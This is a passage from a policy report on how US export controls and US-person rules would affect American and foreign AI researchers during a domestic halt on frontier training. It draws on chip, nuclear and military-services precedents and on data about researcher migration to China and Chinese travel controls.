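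Letting foreigners use a model over the internet is different from sending them the weights. BIS has long held that hosting software on an American server for foreign users is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Giving a researcher in Beijing a password to an American lab's code repository could count as an export, because the researcher would receive code.

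The November rule seems to have made at most minor changes to the US-person rule in Section 744.6. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends the part of the regulations that contains that section, but its outline of the changes describes a new Section 744.24 on data centres and nothing new about what US persons may do. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include a change to the US-person rule either. Cancelling the AI Diffusion Rule would not have altered Section 744.6, because the eCFR's amendment history shows that the AI Diffusion Rule never amended it.

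### Chinese companies' offices in the United States

Some Americans work for Chinese AI developers at offices in the United States. Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, in 2014, and Tencent opened one near Seattle in 2017. ByteDance has recruited researchers in California for Seed, the team that builds its models. Reliable counts of the AI researchers in such offices are hard to find. ByteDance's total US headcount is a poor substitute because most of those employees have worked on TikTok.

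Everyone in these offices is a US person while in the country, whatever their nationality. If BIS required a licence for all work that assists training for a Chinese company, a Seed researcher in California would need one for much of her daily work. This is another reason to doubt the broadest reading of the policy statement. On the narrow reading, she may work on a commercial model for Beijing as long as she does not know of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

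The office can also share a good deal of information with its parent. It can normally send EAR99 training methods to Beijing without a licence, but it needs one to send controlled chip technology and may need one to show that technology to some of its own staff. Officials identified a related risk in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which included a red flag for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

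A domestic halt would bar these offices, like any other lab in the country, from training a frontier model in the United States. It is less clear whether they would have to stop helping with training abroad. A researcher in San Jose could write code, design experiments and read results for a training run done entirely on chips in China. If the order banned only the training itself, she might be able to continue this work, and nothing in Section 744.6 would clearly stop her.

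## What earlier bans on American help abroad achieved

The United States has restricted its citizens' help to foreign programs before, in chipmaking, nuclear power and military work. Americans in these fields have mostly complied once they knew a rule applied to them. It is much less clear that the restrictions hurt the foreign programs. Chinese chip equipment makers moved many of their senior American staff out of technical roles after 2022 but kept growing quickly.

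### How companies reacted in October 2022

BIS issued its chipmaking restrictions on 7 October 2022. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), they covered Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (or with non-planar transistors), flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory at 18 nanometres or below. The law firm expected "total chaos for a while".

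Companies acted within days. According to a memo quoted by TechCentral, ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, told its US employees, including foreign nationals living in the United States, to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China "until further notice". The American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*.

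Chinese firms also moved quickly. Naura, a large equipment maker in Beijing, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, a source told the South China Morning Post. YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), though nobody outside the company knew how many. Some who left had been key to YMTC's advances in flash memory, according to Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*.

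Some of these instructions went further than the law required. ASML's freeze covered every Chinese customer, including plants that made only older chips. Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that companies often suspend business broadly after new restrictions and resume some of it once they have worked out the rules. On the first day of a halt, a government could probably get a fast response from any foreign company with a lot to lose in the United States.

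The number of Americans affected is uncertain. Jeong's *What about US export controls* reports that the Wall Street Journal checked the disclosures and websites of 16 Chinese chip companies and found 43 Americans in senior posts. Most were chief executives, other top officers or vice presidents, and many had spent years at equipment or chip companies in Silicon Valley. At least one of those named held a green card rather than a US passport. Fortune estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives across China's technology companies. Neither figure includes ordinary engineers, who may have mattered more.

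### What happened to the Americans at AMEC

The best-documented case is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which makes machines that etch microscopic patterns into silicon. Gerald Yin, who was born in China and spent two decades in Silicon Valley, founded it in Shanghai in 2004. In October 2022, six of its senior executives and key researchers, including Yin, were US citizens. Soon after the rule came out, the company said its research, production and sales were normal, according to the South China Morning Post.

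AMEC's Americans then gave up board seats or core technical roles over about two years. Two left the board in 2023, citing personal reasons, according to Zhang, in *Tech war*. Huang Qing left the company, while Du Zhiyou stayed on as deputy general manager. In August 2023 AMEC announced that Du and two other Americans would no longer help develop its core technology, and named six new core technical staff. Two more Americans gave up their core technical roles in September 2024. All five remained employees, and AMEC said the last two changes would not significantly harm its research or competitiveness, according to Shen, in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*.

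Yin Zhiyao, the chairman of AMEC, kept his job and gave up his US citizenship. Yicai Global's *Outburst! Yin Zhiyao, chairman of the domestic chip equipment giant China Micro* (2025) reports that the company's annual report listed him as American for 2022, left out his nationality for 2023, and listed him as Chinese for 2024. AMEC gave no reason. People in the industry speculate that he made the change because of the US-person rule, which is plausible. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin planned to sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

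The five who changed jobs and Yin are probably the six Americans the Journal had counted. If so, the rule took five experienced people out of AMEC's most sensitive work, though none of them left the company at the time. The rule also stopped covering Yin, AMEC's founder, who is no longer a US person while he stays outside the United States.

### How the Commerce Department narrowed the rule

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the restrictions after reading public comments. One commenter pointed out that no American ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced chip factory in China could amount to supporting weapons programs. An American at a Dutch or Japanese equipment maker therefore needed a licence for work that non-American colleagues could do without one.

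BIS responded by adding the exemption for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in partner countries, to reduce the "disincentive to employ U.S. persons". It also exempted some servicing at factories that make only older chips, and late steps, such as packaging, that do not make a chip more advanced. The rule also did not cover sites that only develop chips, and do not produce advanced ones.

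Under the new licence policy, BIS would normally refuse applications for China, but would presume approval if a foreign product outside US control could do the same job. The exception shows that BIS thought the rule could achieve little in such cases, because the American supplier would lose a sale and the factory could buy the foreign product instead.

Substitution remained a problem for equipment that needs regular maintenance, because ASML could still use non-American staff to service sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Washington was urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing these machines. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that BIS cannot impose a "foreign persons" rule to match the one for US persons.

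### Losing people and losing equipment

In 2022, Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security predicted that the US-person rule would not just freeze China's chipmaking abilities but lead to "a degradation over time". Nothing like that is visible in the results of the Chinese equipment makers:

| Company | Before or around the rule | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| AMEC | Sales growth above 35 percent a year on average since 2012 | Revenue up 45 percent in 2024, 37 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in the first quarter of 2026 |
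| Naura | 6.05 billion yuan of revenue in 2020; eighth in the world by sales in 2022 | 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025; fifth in the world that year; revenue up 25 percent in the first half of 2026 |

The AMEC figures come from Yicai Global, Tom's Hardware, China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) and Quartr's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (688012) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The Naura figures come from Tom's Hardware, China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) and Li's *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* (2026).

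Revenue at AMEC and Naura cannot show how much harm the loss of their American engineers did. The rules that took those engineers away also stopped American companies from selling advanced equipment to Chinese factories, so the factories had to buy more from Chinese suppliers. The rules therefore reduced the two companies' expertise while increasing demand for their products.

AMEC's profits don't settle the question either. In 2024 its research spending nearly doubled and its net profit fell by 9.5 percent, and in 2025 its gross margin slipped. Some of the extra spending may have gone toward replacing lost expertise, but AMEC was also launching new products, and an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware blamed price competition among Chinese suppliers for pressure on margins.

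Technical progress is a better measure than sales. AMEC says it now develops a competitive new machine in less than two years, down from three to five. Interest from independent customers is stronger evidence than the company's own claim, and DIGITIMES reported that Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC's etching machines around 2024. The two companies wanted a backup in case Washington tightened its rules further, but they would hardly have tested the machines if AMEC's engineering had collapsed after its senior Americans stepped back.

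AMEC may have held up partly because the ban came late. Its American employees had been training Chinese colleagues for 18 years, and those who moved to other jobs within the company could presumably still answer some questions informally.

YMTC is an even harder case to interpret because it lost American employees and its American suppliers' technicians in the same month that it lost access to new American machines. BIS then put it on the Entity List in December 2022. Visiting technicians also bring spare parts, software and a working relationship with the manufacturer, so the effects of losing people and losing equipment overlap. YMTC has nevertheless expanded its capacity since then, as have the memory maker CXMT and the processor maker SMIC.

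The equipment controls had gaps too. Chinese factories stockpiled foreign machines, and SemiAnalysis judged that even after a later tightening, American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers could keep shipping tens of billions of dollars' worth. Rhodium thinks the controls also sped up China's drive for self-reliance. At most, the evidence shows that removing Americans did not, by itself, stop the growth of an industry that could still buy much of its equipment and had already learned a great deal.

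### Nuclear help by permission

American law has restricted help for foreign nuclear programs for much longer. The Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without permission. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain forms of uranium. Ordinary reactors use or produce it, so the ban covers most of the nuclear power industry. The Department of Energy grants permission under 10 CFR Part 810.

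Part 810 starts from the activity and then asks about the country:

1. An American who wants to help with an ordinary power reactor in a listed country, such as France, Japan or South Korea, has a general authorisation. She can start without applying, but has to report the work to the department within 30 days.
2. For the same work in a country that is not on the list, such as China or Russia, she needs a specific authorisation. The Secretary of Energy has to find that the work would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", with the State Department's agreement and after consulting other agencies.
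3. For the most sensitive work, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, she needs a specific authorisation in every country, including close allies.

Part 810, the Department of Energy's rules on nuclear assistance abroad, covers technical advice and training as well as blueprints. It excludes public information and the results of fundamental research. Until 2015, it listed the countries that Americans needed specific permission to help and gave general approval for the rest. Since then it has listed the generally approved countries instead, and help to any other country needs specific permission.

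The third step in Part 810 treats some kinds of knowledge as dangerous wherever they go. The outbound program and the chipmaking rule have no similar step. This approach is closer to the reasoning behind a domestic halt, which makes Part 810 a possible model for an AI rule.

Part 810 can also apply when a friendly country exports American technology. South Korea's main export reactor is based on an American design. When a Korean state company wanted to sell reactors in the Czech Republic, the American firm Westinghouse argued that the sale needed Part 810 approval. In January 2023, the Department of Energy declined to accept the Korean company's filing because a US person had to submit it. The dispute gave Westinghouse considerable influence over a sale between two American allies, and the companies settled in January 2025.

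It is difficult to say whether Part 810 has slowed any country's nuclear program, partly because the US government often authorizes the help. It allowed Westinghouse to transfer its AP1000 reactor technology to China under a 2007 deal, and Chinese engineers later developed a larger reactor from the design. Russia, France and South Korea also sell reactors, so a buyer refused by the United States can usually find another supplier. US controls on Americans' help probably work best for enrichment technology, because few suppliers will share it and many other governments also restrict it.

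Unlicensed help can also go on for years. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited US nuclear experts to assist a Chinese state power company from 1997 until his arrest in April 2016. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 and received two years in prison. The Justice Department described the case as the first of its kind under this part of the Atomic Energy Act.

### Hackers and pilots for hire

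The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict "defense services", which include training foreign forces and helping foreigners design, build or use military equipment. With a few exceptions, Americans need approval to provide these services, even if the client is an ally and all the information is public. The department has a policy of refusing approval for services to China.

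The closest precedent for a restriction on AI researchers is probably the software case of Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. They had worked in US intelligence or the US military, and then for an American contractor that provided cyber services to the United Arab Emirates with State Department approval. In January 2016 they moved to an Emirati company for higher pay. The contractor had warned its employees that they would need a new licence to do the same kind of work there, but the three never got one. They supervised the creation of tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

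In September 2021 they settled with the Justice Department, agreeing to pay a combined $1.685 million, give up their security clearances and accept limits on future work. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if they complied. When they settled, the conduct was between two and nearly six years old, and the Emirati company already had its tools.

Two former US military pilots have faced charges of training Chinese forces. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Duggan, a former Marine, of teaching Chinese pilots to land on aircraft carriers while working with a flying school in South Africa. He denies the charges. Australian police arrested him in 2022, after he had become an Australian citizen and given up his US citizenship. He went to court to fight Australia's decision to extradite him. In February 2026 the FBI arrested Gerald Brown, a former Air Force pilot, in Indiana after he returned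 from more than two years in China.

| Case | Conduct, proved or alleged | Charge | Time from first act to charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, nuclear help to China | 1997 to 2016 | April 2016 | About 19 years |
| Baier, Adams and Gericke, hacking for an Emirati company | 2016 to 2019 | September 2021 | More than 5 years |
| Duggan, pilot training for China | 2010 to 2012 | 2016, kept secret until 2022 | About 6 years |
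| Brown, pilot training for China | From August 2023 | February 2026 | About 2½ years |

These are only the cases that prosecutors brought, so the typical delay for all violations may be longer. Even the fastest case took longer than Chinese labs' current lag behind American ones. AI moves so quickly that a prosecution would usually come after the help had taken effect, so it would mainly serve to deter others.

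The pilot cases also show how easily a buyer can get help from another country. In October 2022 the British government said that up to 30 of its former military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces. China could still have used these instructors even if the United States had perfectly enforced its own ban.

### Which precedent AI resembles

Frontier AI combines features of all three fields:

| | Chipmaking | Civil nuclear power | Military services | Frontier AI |
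|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the knowledge? | Many engineers in several countries | Many engineers in several countries; far fewer for enrichment | Small groups of specialists, often with government training | A fairly small group, many of them at US labs |
| How much does the work depend on equipment? | Almost completely | Almost completely | Little for hacking; aircraft for pilots | Heavily for training a model; hardly at all for giving advice |
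| How visible is it? | Factories are easy to see, and listed companies name senior staff | Plants are easy to see, and many have international inspectors | Often hidden | Large data centres are easy to see; an adviser on a video call is not |
| Do the US rules cover help in friendly countries? | Mostly not since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |

The small number of people involved makes them easier for a government to restrict. The State Department could in principle keep track of everyone who has built phone-hacking tools for American intelligence, since they all needed security clearances. There is no equivalent register of AI researchers, but the most advanced training work happens at a handful of companies that know who does it. A ban on AI help would also be better timed than the chip rule, because AMEC's Americans had already passed on much of what they knew, while many researchers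 at American labs have never worked for a foreign competitor.

An AI researcher can pass on valuable knowledge much faster than an engineer at a chip factory, where etching a new kind of chip takes months of trial and error with a particular machine. One conversation with the researcher can save a foreign lab a great deal of computing. In this way the researcher resembles the former US intelligence staff in the Emirates, whom the government charged only years after they had delivered what their employer wanted.

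A foreign lab's need for equipment makes up for some of this. The hackers needed little more than computers and an internet connection, but a lab that hires an American still needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to use what he knows. The chipmaking and nuclear precedents both suggest that restrictions on people work best when they supplement restrictions on equipment. However, for a Chinese lab already short of chips, an American's most valuable help might be advice on how to train with less computing.

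## Whether researchers would move abroad, and whether the rules would follow them

The 2022 chipmaking rule reached the engineers BIS was aiming at because they were US citizens or green card holders. But many researchers at American AI labs come from China, India or Europe, and those on temporary visas would stop being US persons when they left the country. Few leading researchers have left for China so far, partly because the United States has been the best place to do their work. During a halt, it no longer would be.

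### Who works at American labs

American frontier labs do not publish their researchers' citizenship or visa status, so most studies use the country of a person's undergraduate degree instead. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) samples 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 31 percent had studied in the United States as undergraduates, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India. By 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

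Most foreign AI researchers in the United States came as students. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at top US universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had undergraduate degrees from abroad, including 20 percent from China and 8 percent from India. More than 90 percent of the graduates stayed in the United States at first, whatever their origin. About half of those from China, India and other developing countries in Asia took their first job at a top AI employer, compared with a quarter of the Americans. The category of top AI employers is loose and includes Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google and Nvidia.

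There is little evidence about the frontier labs themselves. Fry and Glennon mention that Meta's Superintelligence Lab hired 11 leading scientists in 2025, all of them immigrants. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* describes an anonymous leak that listed 44 people on the team, half of them reportedly from China.

A foreign degree is weak evidence of someone's legal status today. A researcher who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years. About 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top US doctoral programs in AI planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship, according to CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, an older survey. Applicants born in India and China usually wait longest for a green card because US law limits the number issued each year to people born in any one country.

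Visa data give a much lower figure than degree data. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. That estimate covers AI jobs of every kind, a much broader group than the degree data cover, and leaves out recent graduates working on student visas. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's certified H-1B applications more than tripled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60. Some of these applications may be for renewals or transfers from other employers, so the counts do not show how many people arrived.

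The share of frontier researchers on temporary visas is unknown. It must be smaller than the share born abroad, and it is probably highest among people who finished their doctorates in the past few years.

### Who stays bound after leaving

The rules apply to US citizens wherever they live, but they stop applying to visa holders who leave the country. Immigration law complicates a halt because it requires some visa holders to leave soon after losing their jobs.

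| Status at an American lab | After moving abroad | If a halt ends the job |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Still a US person | Can stay indefinitely |
| Green card holder | Still a US person until the status ends | Can stay indefinitely |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Still a US person for the Commerce Department's rule while the status lasts, but not for the Treasury's | Can stay while the status lasts |
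| H-1B worker | No longer a US person | Usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave |
| Recent graduate working on a student visa | No longer a US person | May spend 90 days unemployed in total, or 150 with the extension for science graduates |

Suppose a halt led a lab in San Francisco to dismiss two researchers, an American and a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa. The American could wait a year to see whether the halt ended. Her colleague would have about two months to find another job in the United States. If he didn't find one, he could join a lab in Shanghai, where he would not be a US person. The halt would thus push out some of the researchers whom the rules would not cover abroad.

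For now, the American could probably take the Shanghai job too, because the US-person rule does not clearly cover ordinary model training. The difference between the two researchers would become important if BIS or Congress extended the rule to AI training, because it would then cover her but not her colleague, as long as he did not start the work before he left.

Visa holders can fall outside the US-person rules without emigrating. A researcher on a visa who flies to Singapore for a week to advise a Chinese lab is not a US person while he is there, although his American employer still is.

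Citizens and green card holders can also escape the rules by giving up their status, but it costs more. A green card holder can do this by filing a form. A citizen can renounce citizenship, as AMEC's chairman apparently did, but normally has to appear before a US consular officer abroad. A citizen worth $2 million or more generally owes tax as though they had sold their assets the day before renouncing. Many people with shares in a frontier lab would be above that threshold. Long-term green card holders can owe the same tax when they give up their status.

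### How many have left so far

The best evidence on departures to China comes from Sheehan and Zhuang. Exactly 100 people in their 2019 sample had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdocs.

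Ten in six years is a low rate for a period that included visa delays, pandemic travel bans and criminal cases against Chinese scientists. But a small group can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

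The sample is small and covers only people who were already established in 2019, so it cannot show how many younger researchers have left or how many never came. Sheehan and Zhuang found signs that more Chinese researchers now stay at home. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the top-tier researchers in the 2019 sample and 28 percent in a similar one from 2022, while the US share fell from 59 to 42 percent.

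A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek seems to point the other way. It traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers, up to its V4 model of April 2026, and found affiliations for 271 of them. Just over half of those, 145 people, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

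The Hoover study starts with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it would mostly find people who went to China or stayed there. A Chinese researcher who joined Google and remained would be in the Carnegie sample but not in this one. Its 70 percent figure is therefore not a rate of return from the United States. The study is better evidence about how much DeepSeek needs American training. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have never had an affiliation outside China.

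Some prominent researchers have left American labs for foreign companies since the start of 2025. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, where he leads research on the Seed team. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yann LeCun left Meta and co-founded a company headquartered in Paris. American labs have also hired from abroad. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026. These cases show that foreign companies can recruit senior people from American labs, but they don't show how often it happens.

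For countries other than China, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a broader count of AI authors and inventors. The net flow into the United States, measured as a twelve-month average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The figure for Britain was 5.2 and for France about zero. The count doesn't show whether fewer people came to the United States or more left, and it covers far more people than the frontier labs employ.

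### Stem cells and the China Initiative

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Aaron Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists and compared them with biomedical scientists in less contested fields. In *Research Policy and the Mobility of US Stem Cell Scientists* (2006), he reported that the stem-cell scientists were more likely to have had job offers from abroad.

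Job offers from abroad are weaker evidence than actual moves. A few well-known stem cell scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, who went from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, but there was no mass departure. Scientists could still use private money, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. Someone frustrated by federal policy could therefore move to California instead of Britain. Researchers would not have that option under a national ban on frontier training, because it would apply in every state.

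The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding ties to China, and many of those cases collapsed. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, rising clearly faster after 2018. By 2021, about two-thirds of those leaving went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

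In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Many more people consider leaving than go, and those who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey. The pandemic, anti-Asian hostility and better jobs in China also make it hard to say how many departures the China Initiative caused.

Departures rose by an estimated 75 percent after the Initiative began, according to one study, which is a rough guide to how strongly scientists react when a government makes them unwelcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 researchers from China worked at American frontier labs. At the rate in the Carnegie sample, about 17 would go to China each year. A 75 percent increase would raise that to about 29, nearly the size of the group that appears on every DeepSeek paper. A modest rise in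 departures could therefore supply the core of a strong lab.

### Why a halt could push harder

The stem-cell policy restricted one source of funding and the China Initiative made individual researchers afraid, but a halt would ban the work itself. It would also take effect on the same day for everyone who trains frontier models, so foreign recruiters would know whom to contact.

The reasons researchers give for staying in the United States suggest that a halt would affect whether they stay. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, an older survey of people with AI doctorates, found that 83 percent had stayed to work in the country. Location mattered most, but those who stayed also often mentioned interesting technical problems and the freedom to pursue their own research. Most of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie sample stayed despite considerable trouble after 2018, but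 they could still do frontier work in the United States, whereas during a halt anyone who wanted to train the best model in the world would have to do it abroad.

American labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, and employees often stay because the shares may rise in value. If investors expected a long halt, employees would also have less financial reason to stay, just as foreign offers arrived.

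Other factors could reduce the number of researchers who move. A ban on frontier training would leave plenty of AI work in the United States, including safety research, smaller models and products built on existing models. Labs could keep their researchers on the payroll during the halt, as companies do with skilled staff when they expect a shutdown to be short. Many researchers might agree with the policy, but those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted an international effort, and signing did not commit them to stay in the country during a national halt.

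Whether researchers would move probably depends most on how long the halt lasts. Few people with children in school would move to another continent over a six-month pause. A halt with no end date would give them a reason to start looking for jobs abroad, and the most ambitious would probably go first because they would lose the most by waiting.

None of the past cases shows how many researchers would move abroad. The rise in departures after 2018 is a reasonable starting point for an estimate, but that estimate could be too low because a halt would remove more of the reason to stay than any earlier restriction did.

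### What would hold people back

The lack of computing power is the biggest obstacle for anyone moving to China. A researcher from a leading American lab is used to testing ideas on a scale that few Chinese labs can match. With fewer chips, she could try fewer ideas and might have to spend much of her time finding ways to use less computing power. Chips are easier to get in France or Britain, but most labs there have far smaller budgets than the one she would be leaving.

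Pay is less of an obstacle to recruiting researchers than it looks. Few foreign labs could match American salaries for a whole research department, but they would not need to. Hiring 100 people at $10 million a year each would cost a lab $1 billion a year, about 6 percent of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026.

Language and family would affect researchers' decisions to move in different ways. An engineer from Ohio who took a job in Beijing would have to work in a second language or rely on colleagues who speak English, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang point out that someone who grew up in Beijing would no longer have to work in a second language. That person may have aging parents in China, but also a spouse with a career in California and children who have never lived anywhere else.

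Researchers' destinations would differ by nationality. When CSET asked about alternatives to a US doctorate, the only respondents who mentioned China had been born there. Excluding respondents' home countries, Britain was the most common alternative, followed by Canada, Germany and Switzerland. These answers are older and concern doctoral study, but they suggest that most non-Chinese researchers would look first at countries the outbound program does not cover.

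The easiest way for a researcher to move abroad might be to transfer within her company, since several American labs have offices in London, Zurich and other cities. She would keep her salary and colleagues, and unless the halt order also covered the company's foreign offices, she might be able to continue the same project.

### Chinese controls on AI staff

The Chinese government has begun trying to avoid losing its leading AI researchers. Since early 2026, it has restricted foreign travel by leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September, officials had told the heads of some AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources expected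 the restrictions to cover more people.

Beijing already had similar limits for university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, as 정 (2026) explains in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. Applying them to private technology firms is new. China also expanded its legal powers in mid-September by introducing travel rules that allow exit bans on technology-security grounds, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

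These controls would keep some Chinese researchers away from American labs, but during a halt they might also discourage people from returning to China. A Chinese citizen who loses his job in California can accept a post in Beijing, but he may not be able to leave again. If the post is important enough, his wife and children might also need permission to visit the United States. Bloomberg suggests that researchers with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Researchers already in the United States face a similar choice about going back.

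The travel limits apply to Chinese citizens, so they would not directly stop an American researcher from leaving Beijing when her contract ends, but she might have trouble taking her work with her. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models, AI agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models online, but that the Chinese government wants more oversight of transfers of the underlying technology. If the rules take effect, a training system she helped build in Beijing could be hard to move to a lab in London.

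The United States could hardly copy China's travel limits, at least for its own citizens, because the Constitution protects their freedom to travel. During a halt, American researchers would therefore be mostly free to go to China, while leading Chinese researchers would still need permission to leave.

### What a mover knows that a lab cannot download

A foreign lab can already read thousands of papers and download models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. It learns much less about failures, because papers usually describe the method that worked. An experienced researcher may remember twenty others that failed. If she tells a new employer that an idea failed in three expensive runs, she can save it months of work without handing over a document.

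She may also know how to diagnose a large training run that is going wrong. Training can become unstable for many reasons, such as a faulty chip, bad data or a setting that worked only on smaller models, and engineers learn to tell these apart by seeing them happen. She may know which small experiments predict how a large model will behave, how to mix different kinds of data, and which former colleagues are worth hiring.

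Tacit knowledge is sociologists' term for knowledge that people cannot easily write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser whose design was already public. Nobody he interviewed had built one from written sources alone. The successful groups had spent time with someone from a laboratory that already had a working laser, and even some groups with such contacts failed.

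AI is in some ways easier to copy than a laser, because code runs the same way in Shanghai as in San Francisco and developers of open-weight models often publish detailed descriptions of their training. DeepSeek built very good models with a staff that mostly had no American experience, so American know-how is not essential for reaching the level of recent Chinese models. It could still help a lab get there sooner or with fewer chips.

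Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a lab whose methods were eight months out of date would need twice as many chips for the same result. A researcher who moved there could not normally make up the whole difference, because much of the progress is already public and no researcher knows everything a large lab has learned. But even a 10 percent saving in computing would be valuable to a lab that could not buy more chips.

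This kind of knowledge also loses value with time. Normally, what a researcher knew when she left an American lab becomes outdated as her former colleagues improve their methods. During a halt they would do much less large-scale training, so her knowledge would stay close to the American frontier for longer. It would be most useful to a lab still trying to catch up. Once that lab had trained better models than any in the United States, her knowledge would no longer set her apart from its other experienced researchers. The first months of a halt would therefore matter most, and people on temporary visas would have to decide where to go during those same months.

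### Whether AI agents make one researcher matter less

AI systems now do much of the work that an engineer who moved abroad would once have done for a foreign lab. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. If agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments, a foreign lab needs fewer experienced programmers. It can also give routine work to an open-weight model instead of recruiting engineers from California.

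However, the same tools can make a good researcher more valuable. Someone who could once supervise three experiments may now supervise a hundred, so knowing which ones to run matters more. An agent can write training code quickly, but it won't have access to what OpenAI learned from a failed run last spring unless that information has become public. The rise in spending shows that researchers are handing over more work, but it doesn't measure how much of their judgment the agents can replace.

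A researcher who moved abroad might also lose access to the best AI agents. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the directive, which barred foreign nationals from using the models, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*). By the start of July Anthropic had clearance to release Fable again (Heath, 2026, *The AI frontier is closing*).

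If Washington imposed a similar block during a halt and kept it in place, a researcher who moved to Shanghai would have to work with Chinese AI agents or older American ones. Today that would probably set her back by some months, though the delay would shrink as Chinese models improved. A block based on nationality could also backfire if it applied to foreign researchers inside American labs, because they would lose their best tools while still in the United States and have one less reason to stay.

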